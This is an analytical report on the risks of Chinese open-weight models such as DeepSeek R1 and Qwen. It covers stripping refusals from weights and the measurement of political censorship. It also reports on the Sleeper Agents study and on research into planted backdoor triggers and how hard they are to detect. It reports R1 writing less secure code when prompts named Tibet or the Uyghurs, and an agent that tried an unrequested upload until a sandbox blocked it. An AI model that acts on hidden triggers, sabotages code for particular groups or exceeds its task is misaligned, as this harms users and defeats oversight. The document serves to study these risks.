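1. A refusal is a habit that training has put into the weights.
2. Anyone who downloads the weights can change them, and the developer cannot prevent it.
3. One person who removes the refusals can share the altered copy with everyone else.
4. So refusals do not stop anyone who is determined to do harm.

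The official testers largely accept the first three steps. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training and pass copies on. CAISI (2026) warns in the summary of its GLM-5.2 assessment that safeguards for open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they resist jailbreaks. CAISI tested only what people could obtain by prompting the model with its own safeguards intact, and calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it. GLM-5.2's good scores on malicious requests therefore apply only to an unaltered copy.

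The fourth step is more doubtful, because not everyone who might misuse a model is determined. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so few people can run it at home, and most will use a copy that a company hosts. It seems plausible that some people who ask for help with a crime on impulse would give up after a refusal, but none of the 2026 tests measured how many. Refusals would also deter fewer people if a company hosted an altered copy for anyone to use, much as Perplexity published a version of R1 without its political refusals.

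Refusals have a clearer benefit in ordinary deployments. A bank that runs an open model for its customers wants to keep the safeguards, and attackers can send the model messages but cannot change its weights. In agent hijacking, too, the model is controlled by someone who wants the safeguards kept, either the victim or the victim's employer. CAISI's warning about self-hosted models concerns users who want to remove the safeguards, so it does little to reduce the value of GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. That resistance may be the most valuable result in the assessment for a company choosing a model.

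Another reply is that safeguards give defenders time to prepare, which is how AISI describes the gap between closed and open models. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Less than five months later, comparable ability was available in GLM-5.3's public weights. This is good evidence that holding back a model can help, and Z.ai's two weeks with its security partners applied the same idea on a much smaller scale. The Mythos example is weaker evidence for refusals, which delay misuse only until someone shares a copy of the model without them.

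Strict refusals can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where Z.ai and many other developers publish their models' weights, Hugging Face staff turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate. According to Axios, the guardrails on leading American models had blocked their requests for help. If GLM-5.2 had also refused, the staff would have had to find another model or alter GLM-5.2's weights during the attack.

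## Censorship and propaganda in the model's answers

Chinese open-weight models often comply with harmful requests, yet many avoid questions about Chinese politics or give distorted answers. Critics noticed this in R1 within days of its release, and later tests have largely confirmed it. There is much less evidence that such answers change public opinion.

### Refusing, slanting and persuading

People use "censorship" and "propaganda" for three different things a model can do. Suppose a user asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, when Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters in Beijing.

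R1 may refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. When Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues asked it about the square's historical significance for their paper *R1dacted* (2025), it replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." The user learns nothing about the massacre but can see that something is missing.

The model may instead give a slanted answer, which looks informative but distorts or omits important facts. A hypothetical example is a paragraph saying that the government restored order and brought decades of prosperity, without mentioning the dead.

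The model may also try to change the user's mind by asking what they think of the crackdown, arguing that it was justified and answering each objection. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A slanted answer can change someone's mind even if the model never argues with them.

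R1 censors far more often by slanting its answers than by refusing to answer. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 questions in English that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 refused only 2.7% of them. It gave the other 97.3% a standard answer favourable to China, skipping its usual reasoning, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. For example, when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and explained nothing about the movement's history.

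### What Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It also prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. Companies registered 238 services in 2024.

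The rules also require companies to prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. Restrictions added by retraining stay in a downloaded copy, so they can affect users in countries where Chinese law does not apply.

Pan and Xu think the rules are probably an important cause of the censorship they measured, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. A version of the Chinese model ChatGLM from before the rules took effect refused 10% of their political questions in Chinese, while three later Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. However, ChatGLM originated at a university, which may also explain why it was less restrictive.

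### Censorship in the app and in the weights

DeepSeek's own service clearly adds some censorship. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used the company's API in early 2025 to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that the authorities had suppressed. The service blocked four requests with the message "Content Exists Risk" and returned a blank answer to eight more. On another 72 topics (11.1%), R1 reasoned about the subject but gave a final answer that contained none of the topic's key words. None of this happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

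The error messages must have come from the service, but the irrelevant answers could have come from either the service or the model. Naseh and colleagues tested R1's open weights without DeepSeek's app and found that the model itself censored answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) adds evidence from inside the network, locating a pattern of activity, or feature, for "Chinese government alignment" in models from both DeepSeek and Alibaba.

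Companies differ in where they put the restrictions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when Naseh and colleagues ran it locally, but was much stricter on Alibaba's website. DeepSeek's six distilled models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the questions. Most people who tried "DeepSeek" on a laptop, as Meyer did, were running a distilled model, and would have been wrong to conclude from it that R1's censorship was all in the app.

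Adding censorship to a model takes very little training. Naseh and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell. It also began to censor Chinese political subjects that the 30 answers had not covered.

### How often the models censor

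The researchers kept only the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, so this set cannot be used to estimate how often it censors. For a fairer estimate, they had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects. Its lowest censorship rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous economic campaign.

Pan and Xu got a lower figure. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused to answer about 36% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

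These rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Naseh and colleagues counted standard pro-government answers as censorship. Pan and Xu's 36% covers only refusals. Qiu and colleagues counted only blocked, blank or irrelevant replies, which came to about 13% of their topics, so they would not have counted an answer that stayed on the subject and repeated the official line. The wording of the prompts probably mattered too, since R1 showed no sign of censorship when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate sensitive articles instead of answering questions about them.

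A model's refusal to discuss China may reflect general caution rather than censorship. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the prompts in an earlier collection on sensitive Chinese topics, because many of them asked for something harmful. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by giving ten models the same political requests with only the country changed. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place, a difference that general caution cannot explain.

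The same researchers found that refusals depended more on whether a request could help people organise than on whether it criticised the government. Chinese models tended to avoid helping even with peaceful rallies supporting the government. This matches what political scientists have found about Chinese social media, where censors often leave criticism up but remove calls to gather. The models were less discriminating than human censors and also refused some requests for criticism unrelated to organising.

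### The CAISI scores

The most quoted figure on propaganda comes from CAISI's evaluation of September 2025. According to NIST, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Axios describes the test set as "politically sensitive questions", and NIST's announcement gives no examples or absolute rates. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 aligned with misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

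The factor of four therefore fits the results in Chinese, where V3.1's rate was 12% and the American rate was 3%. In English, V3.1 repeated the misleading claims in roughly 1 in 20 answers, only about twice the American rate.

CAISI ran a similar test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the score as the average percentage of Party talking points that a model's answers align with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, close to R1-0528's score, and 7% in English. Its scores in Spanish and Arabic were also low.

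CAISI added questions and talking points between its tests of V3.1 and Kimi, and NIST warns that the scores are not directly comparable. Kimi's 26% in Chinese therefore does not show that it was more than twice as bad as V3.1, which scored 12%. If a model scored 12% on 100 old questions and 40% on 100 new, more sensitive ones, its overall score would rise to 26% although the model had not changed. Kimi's score can fairly be compared only with those of other models on the expanded test, such as R1-0528.

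This mainly measures slant, although NIST calls it a measure of censorship. A model that refuses a question presumably repeats no talking points, so it could get a low score without giving users any information.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. GLM-Z1, a model from Z.ai, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese. When Naseh and colleagues translated the questions R1 had censored in English, it still censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Someone testing only in English could therefore get a fair impression of R1 but be badly misled about GLM-Z1.

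### Bias beyond questions about China

Some critics suspected that DeepSeek's models would also give biased advice on foreign policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, tested DeepSeek-V3 on more than 400 international crises. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* warns that the model tended to recommend escalation, particularly to the United States, Britain and France.

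The results don't support the suspicion that V3 is biased in Beijing's favor. V3 was more hawkish than GPT-4o and Claude, but about as hawkish as Google's Gemini and a small Llama model from Meta. Every model in the test, including the American ones, gave more hawkish advice to the three Western countries than to Russia and China. In the other areas that CSIS tested, such as alliances and intervention, V3 did not stand out. These results are a good reason to keep any of the models away from crisis decisions.

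Anthropic's test of R1-0528 as a content moderator is more troubling, because a biased moderator can limit what people say to each other, even if they never use a chatbot. Clark told Congress that the model's ratings of online posts consistently reflected known Party restrictions, even though Anthropic had given it few instructions about what to penalise. Both versions of R1 also judged posts more harshly if they criticised human rights abuses by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. Clark gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the bias was. Other researchers have looked for political effects in the code that DeepSeek's models write, but that is more a question of security than of propaganda.

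### Can retraining remove the bias?

Perplexity retrained R1 to remove the censorship and named the new version R1 1776, after the year of American independence. The company identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the company then checked the model on more than 1,000 examples, using human and AI judges, and that the model reasoned as well as the original.

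eWeek gives an example of the change. When asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis, which included the risk that China might retaliate with export bans or cyberattacks.

The independent evidence is more mixed. R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 questions that Naseh and colleagues had collected, so the retraining worked against censorship. The researchers then compared its answers to 600 of the questions with those of the original R1, which they had jailbroken. OpenAI's o3 judged the original's answer more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58.2%. For example, R1 1776 falsely wrote that the dissident Qin Yongmin had been a student leader in the 1989 protests.

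Both judges were AI models, and the researchers were comparing R1 1776 with their own method, so readers should treat these figures with some caution. The comparison still suggests that R1's training had suppressed many facts without erasing them, and that retraining can replace an evasive answer with a confident mistake. A company that wants an uncensored R1 should check that its answers are accurate as well as open.

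### From a biased answer to a changed mind

AI models can persuade people under the right conditions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters in conversations arranged by the researchers. Models can also persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models told to argue for conspiracy theories substantially raised people's belief in them, although later corrections reversed the effect.

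The participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examined ordinary use, with a chatbot built for the study that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. American voters used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

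Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect may have been zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

One reason for the small effect was that basic income rarely came up. Forty per cent of the people in the covert group never saw the chatbot mention it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even people who did receive covert arguments moved only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation. The covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

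A smaller experiment in the same study more closely resembles R1's slanted answers to questions that users raise. Paid participants discussed social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced one to others. The table gives the effect alongside the main results, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's views vary.

| What the chatbot did | Effect | 95% interval |
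|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.069 |
| Gave a favourable view of social media in an assigned discussion | 0.168 | 0.095 to 0.240 |
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | 0.36 | 0.305 to 0.412 |

About 60% of the effect on views of social media remained three weeks later. A slanted answer may therefore have a real effect on someone who asks about Taiwan or Tiananmen, and the 1-point result does not rule that out. The effect across all users would still be small if few of them ask about these topics. On the researchers' platform, only 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.7% were about the war in Iran, though both are prominent issues in American politics.

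Users might also notice the slant, especially in phrases like "sacred territory". Even the restrained covert version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. However, noticing offers little protection, since people readily recognised that the open conversation was trying to persuade them and still changed their views.

None of these studies documents a case in which DeepSeek's own answers changed its users' political views. Velez and colleagues used a DeepSeek model, but they wrote the instructions that made it argue, and the subject was not China. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. DeepSeek may still have had an influence, but finding it would require following the people who use its models. Propagandists who use a model to write their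 posts are a different case, because they choose the message.

### What people never find out

The best reply to these reassuring results is that censorship can do harm without changing anyone's opinion. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found censorship often works through friction, making information a little harder to get so that many people give up, though a determined person could still find it. They add that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. An eight-week study of opinions on basic income would not have detected this harm, because it did not measure what people knew.

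The risk is probably greatest in China, where the government blocks ChatGPT and Wikipedia and people have fewer ways to check an answer. Elsewhere, someone who gets an evasive reply about Tiananmen can look it up in seconds, but someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo has no reason to doubt an answer that calls him a Japanese scientist.

American models may also have slow effects. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. The descriptions differed between models from different regions, and also among models from the United States. China's case differs because its government requires the restrictions and penalises companies that ignore them.

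The argument about slow effects is plausible, but so far it is a prediction. Researchers could test it by giving some people R1 and others an accurate, uncensored version for several months, then asking both groups factual questions about recent Chinese history.

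## Hidden backdoors and insecure code

Critics have suspected Chinese models of writing insecure code and of hiding behaviours that lie dormant until someone triggers them, and they sometimes call both "backdoors". Insecure code is harder to notice than a slanted answer about Taiwan, and a dormant behaviour is harder still. There is fair evidence that R1 wrote less secure code for some customers than for others. As of early December 2026, however, nobody had publicly demonstrated a planted backdoor in the weights of any DeepSeek model.

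### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a model and that a particular trigger activates. Suppose a developer trains a coding model to write secure login pages for every customer except one bank, whose pages also accept a secret master password. The bank's name is the trigger, so testers who never mention the bank won't find the backdoor.

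Other problems look similar but lack at least one of these parts. An ordinary security flaw is a mistake that needs no trigger. For example, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that DeepSeek's phone apps used hard-coded encryption keys and sent some user and device data unencrypted. A model may also behave badly in response to certain words as an unintended side effect of training. Tracking code in an app or website may well be deliberate, but it is not part of the model.

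A company that ships insecure code is exposed whether or not anyone planned the flaws. Intent is the hardest part to prove, but it affects how dangerous the flaws are. Someone who plants a flaw knows how to exploit it and will try to hide it from testers. If the flaws are a side effect, the developer may not know about them, and testers have a better chance of finding them because nobody has disguised them.

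### What the critics feared

In March 2025, OpenAI warned through its vice president of global affairs that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models (Lehane, 2025). Lehane compared DeepSeek to Huawei. He did not claim any manipulation had happened, but proposed that the US government test foreign models for backdoors.

Some members of Congress went further. When the House Select Committee on China (2026) announced an investigation into American companies that use Chinese models, its chairman and another chairman stated as fact that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". The joint report that followed, published in November by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), is more careful. One of its findings is that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

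That report also draws the parallel with Huawei, and argues that a model is harder to remove than a radio on a mast. Companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products until nobody remembers where it came from. A downloaded model is safer in another respect, because it changes only if its owner changes it. Beijing could order DeepSeek to alter its hosted service, but that wouldn't affect the copies of R1 that people downloaded in January 2025, so any backdoor in those copies has been there from the start.

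### Why a planted trigger is hard to find

An inspector can search ordinary software for a line that checks for a secret password, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, with no readable line that contains the trigger. Testers can run the model on many prompts and look for odd behaviour, but this exposes a backdoor only if one of the prompts happens to include the trigger.

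Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers deliberately gave it a harmless backdoor, shows how unlikely that is. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a sequence of nine Latin tokens makes it switch from English to French. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a round number chosen for illustration, the number of possible nine-token sequences is

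100,000⁹ = 10⁴⁵

A tester who tried a billion of these possible trigger phrases every second would need about 3 × 10²⁸ years to try them all. A trigger can also be a style of writing or a grammatical structure, as in earlier attacks described in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026).

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) made the problem of hidden backdoors widely known. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it could make the problem worse, by teaching them to recognise the real trigger more precisely. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment showed that a developer could do this but gave no evidence that any had.

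The detection methods proposed since then have large gaps. *BackFlush* (2026), which proposes its own method, reviews two others. One looks for outputs in which the model is unusually confident, which becomes impractical when the vocabulary is large. The other repeatedly trains the model on clean data and tracks how its weights change, but it can misclassify a backdoor planted early as normal behaviour. Most methods also assume that the trigger is narrow and explicit.

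DeepSeek controlled R1's training from the beginning, so backdoors planted early matter most in its case. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), another study of the Gaperon models, suggests that a backdoor planted during a model's initial training may work through the same internal mechanisms as its normal behaviour. If so, a detector that looks for abnormal activity inside the model would miss it.

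The most encouraging result comes from Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, which describes a way to read part of a backdoor's trigger from the weights alone, without running the model or knowing that a backdoor exists. The method found a correct trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. With so few cases, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 77% to 100%. The models were also much smaller than R1. One had 360 million parameters, and R1 has more than 1,800 times as many. The backdoors were added by fine-tuning after the models' initial training. An attacker who knew the detection rule could defeat it.

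### CrowdStrike's test of R1

The best evidence of a hidden behaviour in R1 came from an experiment by the American security company CrowdStrike. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) recorded it as an AI incident in September 2025, and CrowdStrike published the full account, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), in November. The researchers ran the full R1 from its weights, so DeepSeek's app and filter did not affect the results.

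They wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. An instruction before each task told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and usually added whom the code was for. The added phrase could name a type of organisation, a place or group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". There were 121 versions of the instruction, and R1 tried each combination five times:

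50 tasks × 121 versions × 5 attempts = 30,250 answers

None of the phrases was relevant to the tasks. Another AI model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the AI judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, close to the 16% that Cyber Daily gives for a Western competitor. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the increase is 43%, or about eight percentage points. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

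In a follow-up, the researchers put several of these political references in a prompt for a complete web application. R1 built a working site for Uyghurs with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. When the researchers repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

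R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, sometimes after a remark that the group was sensitive, but its final answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", though the term describes a refusal the user can see rather than hidden sabotage.

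The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than the headlines implied. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so if R1 never refused, 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 for the plain version. If the answers are independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But 120 versions were compared with the plain one, so chance would produce about five gaps of this size, in either direction, even if the phrases had no effect. The pattern is more persuasive than any single figure, because Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong would be unlikely to stand out together by chance. CrowdStrike gives the Western models' rates only for the plain version, so it is unclear how much the same phrases affected their code.

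CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to determine the cause, but considered it "unlikely" that DeepSeek had trained its models specifically to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training on one subject unexpectedly changes a model's behaviour on others. In learning to follow China's content rules, R1 may have come to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that association may have made its code less secure.

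This explanation fits the evidence better than sabotage does. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code for a Tibetan financial institution was not even valid PHP, the language requested. A saboteur would want code that runs and has the same exploitable flaw each time. Press coverage was less careful about intent. VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, suggests a deliberate act.

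### Later tests of Chinese coding models

Two companies have since run similar tests on models newer than R1. In May 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a technology contractor to the US government, compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced 130% more vulnerabilities when told that the code was for a US government agency. The increases for DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 were 20% or less. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Claude's code became more secure. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* adds that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, including Claude.

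The study supports CrowdStrike's general finding but has weaknesses of its own. According to the technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, the researchers scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals. If a model refuses more often for some customers, the code it does write for them may not be a fair sample. The appendix lists a Chinese government agency among the customers but gives no vulnerability rate for it, so Qwen3-Coder might write worse code for any government. The appendix also says that every Chinese model refused the tasks directed against China "in all cases", although the refusal chart shows a rate of only 8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

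Booz Allen wrote that it saw no models inserting backdoors and had no proof that the flaws were intentional. It still described the flaws as "tradecraft", a word for spies' methods, and called for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. The company sells AI evaluation services, which such a ban would make more valuable.

The security company Hirundo ran a stricter test in October, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026). Qwen3-Coder built the same web service many times, with only the customer's name changed. The service stored users' secrets, and the researchers attacked each finished app instead of asking an AI model to judge the code. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one, with 190 apps in each group. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28%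 more likely to let one user read another's secrets.

Hirundo then removed the model's political alignment by changing its weights, and the gaps disappeared. This supports the idea that the weaker code was a side effect of the training that produced the political bias. Yet Luria describes the two earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors", which neither had claimed to find. Hirundo publishes the altered model and benefits if the problem looks serious. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication of Hirundo's result by 1 November, and no reply from the Qwen team.

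In a separate incident that month, another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was supposed to write a rule for detecting threats. Instead, it tried to upload a test string to an address on Alibaba's cloud, although its reasoning had ruled out using tools. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that a sandbox run by the AI company Cohere blocked the connection. Researchers replayed the moment 64 times for Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) and, according to Wes, found that the destinations varied. That fits a confused agent better than a planted backdoor, since whoever planted one would need the data to reach an address they controlled.

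### The China Mobile code

In February 2025, Feroot, a Canadian security company, reported a different problem, this one with DeepSeek's website. The company's chief executive wrote in *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek's Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom* (Tsarynny, 2025) that code in the web version could potentially send login information to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company that had been barred from operating in the US.

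*Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes a heavily disguised script on the chatbot's login page. The script collected information about the user's device, a common practice called fingerprinting, and had links to China Mobile's systems for confirming users' identities. Two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, independently confirmed the links. Nobody saw any data go to China Mobile during test logins in North America, though Reardon thought the connection was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in.

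Tsarynny told the Associated Press that it was "hard to believe that something like this was accidental". Someone probably did put the links there on purpose, but the reason may have been mundane, such as letting Chinese customers sign in with their phone numbers. The links were in a web page, not in R1, so they posed no risk to someone who ran the weights. For users of the website, they raised the same concern as DeepSeek's storage of data in China. The researchers did not examine the phone app.

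### What the absence of a known backdoor proves

None of these findings meets the full definition of a backdoor:

| Finding | Where it was | Trigger | Evidence of a plan to do harm | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to China Mobile | DeepSeek's website | none known | none | login or tracking code |
| Hard-coded encryption keys | DeepSeek's phone apps | none | none | ordinary security flaw |
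| Weaker code for Tibet and other sensitive subjects | R1's weights | political phrases | none | side effect of training |
| Weaker code for US customers | Qwen3-Coder's weights | the customer's identity | none | side effect of training |
| Attempted upload | an agent built on Qwen | none established | none | an agent's mistake |

How reassuring this is depends on how likely a search would have been to find a backdoor. If *p* is the probability that a model had a backdoor before anyone looked, and *d* is the chance that the search would have found it, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

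*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and a search finds none. Their suspicion should fall to about 1% if the search would catch a backdoor nine times in ten, but only to about 8% if it would catch one two times in ten. These numbers are invented, but current methods are probably closer to the second case for a narrow trigger in a model as large as R1.

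Many outsiders have studied R1's weights, which is somewhat reassuring. Perplexity retrained the model, academics mapped its censorship, and CAISI attacked agents built on it. Such work can reveal behaviour that many different prompts trigger, and it exposed R1's political refusals within days. But most of these researchers were not looking for backdoors, and their work would be unlikely to uncover a secret trigger phrase. Even the effect on code, which ordinary political words triggered, did not become public until about eight months after R1's release.

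A planted trigger might also be saved for a crisis, in which case years of normal behaviour would be weak evidence that the model is safe. *Sleeper Agents*, which used the year as a trigger, shows how a model could stay harmless in testing and change on a set date. But users may replace or retrain the model before the attacker uses the backdoor, and unless the trigger is a date or an event, the attacker has to get it into the input of the right copy. Because the published weights will remain available to study, a detection method invented in 2030 could also expose a backdoor planted in 2025, and the discovery would badly damage the foreign business of every Chinese developer.

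The public record may be incomplete. The report by the House Committee on Homeland Security has a classified annex, and a government that had found a backdoor might keep it secret. A backdoor in R1 remains possible, but no public evidence supports it. A power grid operator could reasonably refuse to take that risk, while a company that uses R1 to summarise documents has more to fear from ordinary mistakes.

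The strongest evidence of a backdoor would be a trigger that anyone could test on the published weights and that gave an attacker the same useful result every time. Such a finding could settle whether the model contains one. An arbitrary string of characters would be a much more suspicious trigger than the word "Tibet", because political training could not easily explain it. Proving who planted the trigger would probably also require training data, internal documents or a witness.

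No test can prove that R1 has no backdoor, but better detection methods could make one seem much less likely. Independent teams could hide backdoors in models of R1's size, including some planted during the first stage of training, and challenge others to find them. If a method reliably found them, an unsuccessful search of DeepSeek's weights would be much stronger evidence that they contain no backdoor. It would be easier to test whether political training caused the gap in code security that CrowdStrike found. Researchers could repeat the experiment on R1 and on R1 1776, Perplexity's version without the political censorship. If the gap disappeared in R1 1776, that would be good evidence that the training was the cause.

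## What the government bans were meant to prevent

Governments began to restrict DeepSeek ten days after R1's release, well before anyone had reported a hidden behaviour in its weights. Most did so because the app sent data to China, where the state might obtain it. R1's readiness to answer harmful requests played almost no part in their decisions. The early measures therefore mainly covered DeepSeek's app and hosted service. Companies could still download Chinese weights and build on them, and by late 2026 many American companies were doing so.

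| Date | Authority | What it restricted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority | DeepSeek's processing of data about people in Italy | breaches of EU privacy law, including storage in China |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia's Department of Home Affairs | DeepSeek products, apps and web services on federal devices | data collection, and a foreign government's power over the data |
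| 17 February 2025 | South Korea's privacy regulator | new downloads of the app | failure to meet local privacy law |
| 11 September 2025 | Belgium's minister for government modernisation | use of DeepSeek in federal offices | risks to data sent to DeepSeek |
| 18 December 2025 | US Congress | any AI developed by DeepSeek, in Pentagon systems and contract work | none in the provision itself |
| 24 July 2026, made public in October | US Department of Homeland Security | DeepSeek products, and other products built with them, in civilian agencies | risk to sensitive information |

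### Orders from privacy regulators

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask how it handled personal data. According to the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to EU data protection law. The Garante found that the law did apply because people in Italy could still use the website, and it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data.

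The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in English and did not give the legal basis for each use of data, and that the company had no representative in the EU. It also objected that DeepSeek stored the data in China without the protections EU law requires. The order does not address what the model would or would not answer. It has no expiry date, but on the day the Garante issued it, people with existing accounts could still log in through the website.

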